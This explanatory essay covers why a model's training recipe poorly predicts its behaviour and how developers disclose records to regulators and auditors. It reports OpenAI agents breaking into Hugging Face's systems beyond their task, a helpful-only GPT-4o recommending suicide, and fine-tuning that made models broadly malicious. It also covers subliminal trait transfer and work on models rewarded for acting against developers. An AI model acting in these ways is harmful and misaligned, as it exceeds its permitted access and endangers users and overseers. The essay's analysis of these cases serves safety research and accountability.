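Here Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a model scores 40% and α is 0.2, ten times the computation should raise its score to about 56%. The team fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about two percentage points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

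These results are compatible with the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and kept the data and the ratio of tokens to weights fixed while they extrapolated. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. A forecaster can therefore use this method once an ability has begun to appear, but not to predict which new abilities a larger model will have, which is often more important for risk assessment.

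Newer methods predict better by using more detailed measurements. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted the final accuracy of OLMo 3 7B on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, from the first eighteenth of its training. Extrapolating from the loss gave an error of 9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a measure designed for the task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduced a neural network that uses the losses on individual tokens instead of their average and beat a standard scaling law by 44% across 66 tasks. Both methods need measurements from the training run, which a description of the recipe doesn't include.

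*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that, in reinforcement learning, the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows. The researchers measured this on 1,000 problems set aside from the collection used for training. The curve can therefore show how much a model will improve on the kind of problem it practises, but not whether the improvement will transfer to other kinds.

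### One training process, several models

Even a perfect forecast of a system's test score would not fully predict its behaviour. This was the main finding of an influential 2020 paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model in which the number of infected people initially grows at a daily rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and γ is the recovery rate.

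Suppose the early data show a growth rate of 0.1. This fits β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 perfectly, but it fits β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05 just as well. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infected in the first case and about 30% in the second. Fitting the early data more carefully would not show which pair is correct.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained image classifiers repeatedly by the same process, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated images. Models trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in accuracy when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

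These classifiers are a real-world version of Srivastava's two cars, which drive identically except in snow. Someone who knew the full recipe could not have predicted which classifier would perform badly on photographs from a new camera, because all of them were built with the same recipe. Testing each classifier on such photographs would easily have identified it.

The experiments are old, and the models were far smaller than today's. Some evidence suggests that large models are less sensitive to how developers train them. In the 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues, the share of training settings that gave nearly the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for those with 134 million. But this result concerns the loss, and models with similar loss can still behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers did despite nearly equal scores on the ordinary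 test.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers can also misjudge what a model will learn from data they chose and understand. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, even though the answers still contained insecure code.

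Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to training on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers and asked the copies 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

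Every set of incorrect answers used to train GPT-4o made it broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning was used to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

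The effect can be large in other models too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B originally gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. The rate varied greatly between questions and was generally highest on questions about safety and harm.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, the tool three teams had used in Anthropic's hidden-objectives experiment. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

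This suggests how training a model on bad car advice could lead it to suggest robbing a bank. During pretraining, a model reads about many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice favours any change that makes bad advice more likely, and acting more like a villain is one such change. Villains also do things like rob banks, so the model may start to suggest those too. The result depends on what the model had already learned, as it did when random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics, and a description of the fine-tuning doesn't include that.

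A programmer who reviewed the 6,000 answers in the training data would have found the security flaws and could have predicted that the model would write insecure code. But before 2025, hardly anyone would have predicted that it would also give advice about robbing banks. Because researchers have now run the experiment, an evaluator who finds wrong answers in a dataset has good reason to test the model's behaviour much more widely.

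Inspection can also find a problem before ordinary tests do. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. With only 5% bad data, the models scored zero for misalignment, but the toxic-persona feature was already clearly more active. A reviewer who read 100 random examples from the 5% dataset would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, but might not recognise it, particularly if it was only subtly wrong.

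*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Emergent misalignment may therefore be partly predictable, but this method requires the original model's weights as well as the training recipe.

### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

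The insecure code was flawed data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also pick up a trait from data that look completely harmless. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that didn't fit the required format and fine-tuned a "student" model only on the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

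In this kind of experiment, researchers ask the teacher for data such as up to ten more numbers of at most three digits. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), such data show little or no trace of the teacher's preference to a human reader or an AI judge. Yet the student may mention owls even when answering everyday questions. Researchers have also passed traits from teacher to student through code and written reasoning, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images. The effect grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

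The effect is easier to understand if the teacher and student started with the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Its output on number tasks is a + 2b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 2, which also raises its number output from 3 to 5.

A student now starts from the original weights and trains only to match the teacher's number output. Because b has twice as much effect on that output as a, training changes b twice as fast, and it ends with a = 1.4 and b = 1.8. The student's number output is now 5, and its liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.8, though its training had nothing to do with owls. In a different model, the liking for owls might depend on a weight that doesn't affect the number output, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

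Real models have billions of weights, but the example fits the finding that subliminal learning works most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. There are exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher's data covered a broad range of subjects. It also describes a method in which a biased teacher selects examples from an existing dataset instead of writing its own.

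An evaluator could read every number in Cloud and colleagues' dataset and find no reference to owls. The dataset's history would be much more informative. An evaluator who knew that the numbers came from a model told to love owls, and that this model had the same origin as the student trained on the numbers, would now easily see the risk that the student would come to love owls too. This matters in practice because developers often train models on the output of other models. But if the model producing the data has a fault that its developer hasn't noticed, even a complete history won't include it.

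### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

A recent release shows how hard it can be to predict whether a model will have a dangerous ability from a true statement about its training. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

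An outsider might also have known that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. Since Moonshot had cut hacking material from the new model's training, the outsider could reasonably have guessed a score near or below 33%. The new model scored 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A version that Moonshot trained without the cuts scored 90.5%, and DeepSeek's rival V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

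Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. Removing the material prevented less than 10 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the training. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory and testing it, so general practice at programming and long tasks probably helped a lot. The new model also started with whatever security knowledge K3 had, because Moonshot built it from K3.

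The company's programming scores would also have been a poor guide to the gain in hacking. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. Hardly anyone would have expected a five-point gain in programming to come with a gain of almost 48 points in hacking, although the two tests have different scales.

The measured effect of the cuts also depends on the measure used. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the test allowed three attempts at each task and gave the model the program's source code and a short hint. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the drop from 90.5% to 81% within three attempts would correspond to a drop from about 54% to about 43% on a single attempt. The failure rate over three attempts doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The removal had a real effect, but someone who knew only about the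 removal could not have predicted the size of that effect or how well the model would still perform.

Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This is hard to reconcile with his own account that Moonshot traced the skill partly to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. But Moonshot may have included those tasks to improve the model's general programming and security skills, without intending to produce a strong attacker.

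### What developers can and can't predict

Developers say that their models surprise them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments and that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He adds that the results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. He thinks nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation (how a model will apply what it learned to new situations) or is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

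He cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Someone who knew about the training might have expected the agents to respect all of these limits or none.

For internal tests, OpenAI keeps a version of GPT-4o that it trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. Wang and colleagues discovered that this version sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not mentioned it. Nobody had known about this behaviour, which the researchers think was probably a side effect of training the model to be helpful regardless of the consequences.

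Insiders can be wrong about the pace of progress too, as Wei was about how soon AI would settle a Millennium Prize Problem.

But developers who are sometimes surprised can still predict much better than outsiders. They have watched many similar training runs, so they don't have to reason from the recipe alone. According to Maier, Moonshot saw the model's hacking skill rise steadily as post-training increased. Someone at the company could have extended that trend and expected a high score. Moonshot could also train a version without the cuts, and that is how we know that removing the material made a difference of 9.5 points. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a programming test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation.

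In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much experience with related training runs helps AI models predict how a run will go. They collected records of 682 real training runs and showed the models the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and some of its code. The models then predicted the rest of the curve. Seeing related runs reduced their error on loss curves by 39%.

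In another test, each pair of runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves could not show which run would end up better. Picking the run that was ahead at that point gave the right answer 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked all 36 pairs correctly after reading a description of the change. This is good evidence that knowing how runs were built can be very useful for comparing two otherwise similar ones. That knowledge is harder to use for a single run, and none of the methods reliably identified in advance which runs would fail.

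The forecasters in this study were AI models rather than developers, and they predicted training curves rather than behaviour such as hacking or giving malicious advice. Still, their advantage came from information that developers routinely collect and outsiders seldom see. Developers' forecasts are probably best for abilities they already measure. Moonshot could track the rise in hacking skill because it had a test for it. OpenAI had no chart of how often its internal version of GPT-4o recommended suicide, because nobody had thought to check for this.

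## Who gets to know how a system was built?

Developers hold the records that could explain a model's score or behaviour. Outsiders see them only if the company publishes them, a law requires disclosure, or the company gives an auditor access. As of December 2026 all three happen to some extent, but regulators can demand much more than the public sees, and auditors see what each company agrees to show them.

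One test of an arrangement's usefulness is whether it would have revealed the facts that mattered in earlier cases. An assessor would want to know about the data, such as NVIDIA's 22,000 contest problems, the methods, such as the penalty that accidentally affected the reasoning text of a Google model, and the conditions of use, including how many attempts and which tools produced a score.

### What companies publish

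Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models has measured public disclosure by developers since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) Its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company has disclosed how it acquired its training data. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, compared with averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

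The fall since 2024 may not mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers also raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be only about 45.5, so their inclusion explains just part of the fall. It is hard to tell how much of the rest reflects greater secrecy without rescoring the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 standard.

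Transparency scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, and researchers compiled reports for six others. The companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher.

The missing information matters more to an assessor than the total score, and companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computation and how people use their models after release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. The three most transparent companies sell mainly to other businesses, which can presumably ask for documentation before they buy.

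The index covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so it can't show how much companies have disclosed about the models of late 2026. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private rather than public disclosure. European law is an example of this.

### Why "intended purpose" was a poor fit

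In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A program for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk, so its provider had to document the program's data, design and accuracy, while the provider of a spam filter had almost no duties.

Basing documentation requirements on a system's intended purpose suits a loan model, because a regulator can compare the documents with the one job the model does. But the developer of a general-purpose model could truthfully say that it intended no high-risk purpose, and would then not have to give the regulator anything. If another company built a hiring tool on the model, that company would have to document training data it had never seen. Counting every possible use as an intended purpose would have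 been no better, because every general-purpose model would then be high-risk, even one that people used only to write poems.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the categories based on purpose but adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models that apply however customers use the models.

### What European law requires

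The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation since August 2025. The documentation must cover the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computation used. It must also explain where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned them. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can request the documentation. Freely licensed open models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

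This is close to what an assessor needs, but its usefulness depends heavily on how detailed the documentation is. A developer might describe thousands of contest problems only as "curated programming data". The documentation would also reveal an accidental penalty only if the developer had noticed it.

The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers use the Commission's template to name large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text. They also name the models on the market that produced any synthetic data, information that would help someone worried about traits passing from one model to another. But developers report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens.

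A summary organised by volume can easily omit the training data that most affects a test score. If each of NVIDIA's 22,000 problems took up 1,000 tokens, together they would make up about two millionths of a ten-trillion-token training set. The summary is better suited to helping copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, which was largely its purpose.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, adds a more detailed report for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the relevant chapter sends this report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report outlines the training method and data, and how they differ from those of the company's earlier models. It also covers the results of risk tests, the safeguards, and how the company expects people to use the model. The public sees at most a summarised version.

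Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the legal duties behind the code. Among the documents produced under current rules, the model report probably comes closest to giving an assessor the necessary facts about data, methods and use. However, an independent researcher who wanted to check a benchmark score could not read it.

### Whether regulators can use their powers

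The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company for giving it false or misleading information, so a developer's private account of its training is now more credible than a social media post. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

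The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could be important because a regulator reading a company's documents may not know what the company left out.

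The EU unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that some in Europe have criticized the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even a full set of training records would be of little use to a regulator that lacks the staff to search them.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The episode suggests why the office needed enforcement powers, but it is little evidence of how well the office uses them, because it did not have them yet.

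According to the same article, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original part of the Act, which is based on intended purpose, will therefore take full effect well after the part that legislators added for general-purpose models.

### California and the White House accord

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers of the most computation-intensive models must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and any part outside evaluators played. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use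 internally. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe the kind of material they removed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York law also requires safety frameworks and system cards.

SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage risk, but not how they built the model. A reader of the published documents might learn that a model had passed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, but not whether its training had included similar tests.

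There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the White House has published. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also don't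 specify which records an auditor may see, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor while showing it very little.

| Item | Who receives it | Legal force | What an assessor would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Binding | Data and methods, in as much detail as the developer recorded |
| EU information for companies that build on a model | Those companies | Binding | Abilities, limits and an outline of the data |
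| EU summary of training content | The public | Binding | Main sources of data by volume |
| Model report under the EU code | AI Office | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Outline of data and methods, risk tests and expected use |
| SB 53 framework and release report | The public | Binding | Risk tests and safeguards |
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Binding | Catastrophic risks from models used inside the company |
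| External audit under the White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Voluntary | Not specified |

Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model. OpenAI had not released its Olympiad model or the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture when it announced their results. Even under today's rules, it could have made either announcement without publishing a training summary or a release report.

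### The case for secrecy

AI companies used to publish much more about how they built their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and listed five sources of training text with the share each contributed. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave the model's results on dozens of exams but not its size, hardware, training computation, data or training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models. Readers could see that GPT-4 did well on a bar exam, but they had to rely on OpenAI's check of whether the questions had been in the training data.

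The commercial argument for secrecy is that copying a training recipe costs much less than discovering it. If a company tries a hundred methods and one works, a rival who reads about it saves the cost of the other 99. Companies might then invest less in research, or in the safety work that their revenue pays for.

Publication could also help people cause harm. If Moonshot had published exactly which tasks improved Kimi's hacking skills, safety researchers would have learned from the list, but so would anyone who wanted to train a better attacker. Details of a company's monitoring could show people how to avoid it. If the company shares the weights themselves, everyone with a copy could leak them.

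These reasons justify withholding some facts but are much weaker for others. A rival gains almost nothing from learning how many near-copies of a benchmark's questions a developer found in its data, or whether a penalty applied to a model's reasoning text. Google disclosed whether such a penalty applied in its own training run. Pachocki gave a rough limit on Astra's depth of computation without publishing the design. Companies may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding copyright lawsuits or questions about an impressive score.

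IBM, which scored 95 points, shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so it may have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Showing records to an auditor without publishing them

Good reasons for keeping a system's development secret are usually reasons not to make the details public, and developers could still share them with auditors. Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors more than the ability to query a model, and proposed technical, physical and legal ways to do so safely.

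A company can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let auditors run their methods remotely. An auditor might send a program that reads the model's internal activity and get back only the measurements. The same approach could work for training data. An auditor could submit 500 benchmark questions and receive a count of the training documents that closely resemble each one. That would answer the question about contamination without revealing the rest of the data, provided that the company searched all of it.

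Some audit work requires reading code and documents, which are easy to copy. As a physical safeguard, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work at a secure site, on machines they can't take away. The legal safeguards are confidentiality agreements and penalties for breaking them, as in financial auditing, where outsiders routinely examine companies' confidential records.

Together these measures could give an auditor nearly everything needed for an assessment. The public would get only the auditor's conclusions and would have to trust that the auditor was competent, independent and free to report bad news. Now that companies are trying such arrangements, all three conditions have come into dispute.

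### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company host a team of outside evaluators with "employee-like access". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge, which covers training processes as well as finished models.

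Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic shows this material to independent evaluators and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. It began in October with six people from METR, the non-profit that measures models' time horizons. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't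 veto those conclusions. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Outside evaluators have already revealed information to the public that testing a model could not. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites a recent METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to significantly speed up its own model development. This is a fact about the conditions in which AI is used, and it matters a great deal for forecasting the pace of progress.

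Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, but the programme the company announced on 16 November is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the four organisations involved. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved copies of the model, samples of its attempts and monitoring records. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

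Apollo Research, whose task is closest to the problems with chains of thought, is to investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors could detect reasoning of that kind. OpenAI promised it relevant training data and records of interventions during training. Such records could reveal a misplaced penalty like Google's, which querying the model could not identify with certainty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months.

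The non-profit Transluce has the most openly documented terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models and their unedited chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. If one of these were a model like the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture, Transluce could study it but not tell the public what it found. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

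Critics want evaluators to be able to talk freely to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", and that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. This objection is strong because an evaluator can request a record only after learning that it exists. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

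By early December one of the pilots was in dispute. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe publicly the limits of its work. Without that right, readers could easily have mistaken a report on a small part of one training run for an examination of OpenAI's models in general.

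### Whether the law should require it

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes turning such arrangements into law. The legislation it outlines has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The main weakness of the current pilots is that a company can withdraw access when an evaluator finds something embarrassing, and a law could prevent that.

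In 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to a company's own advantage. In September 2026, two months before Amodei outlined his legislation, Sacks argued in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that developers are responsible for safety and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

The charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan is partly justified, because hosting evaluators is expensive. Anthropic can afford to host several teams, but a start-up with thirty employees could not, so a rule that applied to every developer would protect the largest companies from competition. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by limiting the duty to large developers, as California did with the main requirements of SB 53. But the charge is about who would benefit from the law, not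 whether evaluators would learn what they need for an assessment or whether developers can be relied on to volunteer it.

Gyges worries that AI companies may influence their evaluators. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. Outsiders can't repeat METR's work, so these facts matter more than they would for published test results, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

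Anthropic proposed a partial remedy earlier in 2026. The Decoder reported that its plan would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would create a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. This is meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient auditor. The deadlines published under the White House accord include no such system, so each company can choose its own auditor by 31 December, even one that asks to see very little.
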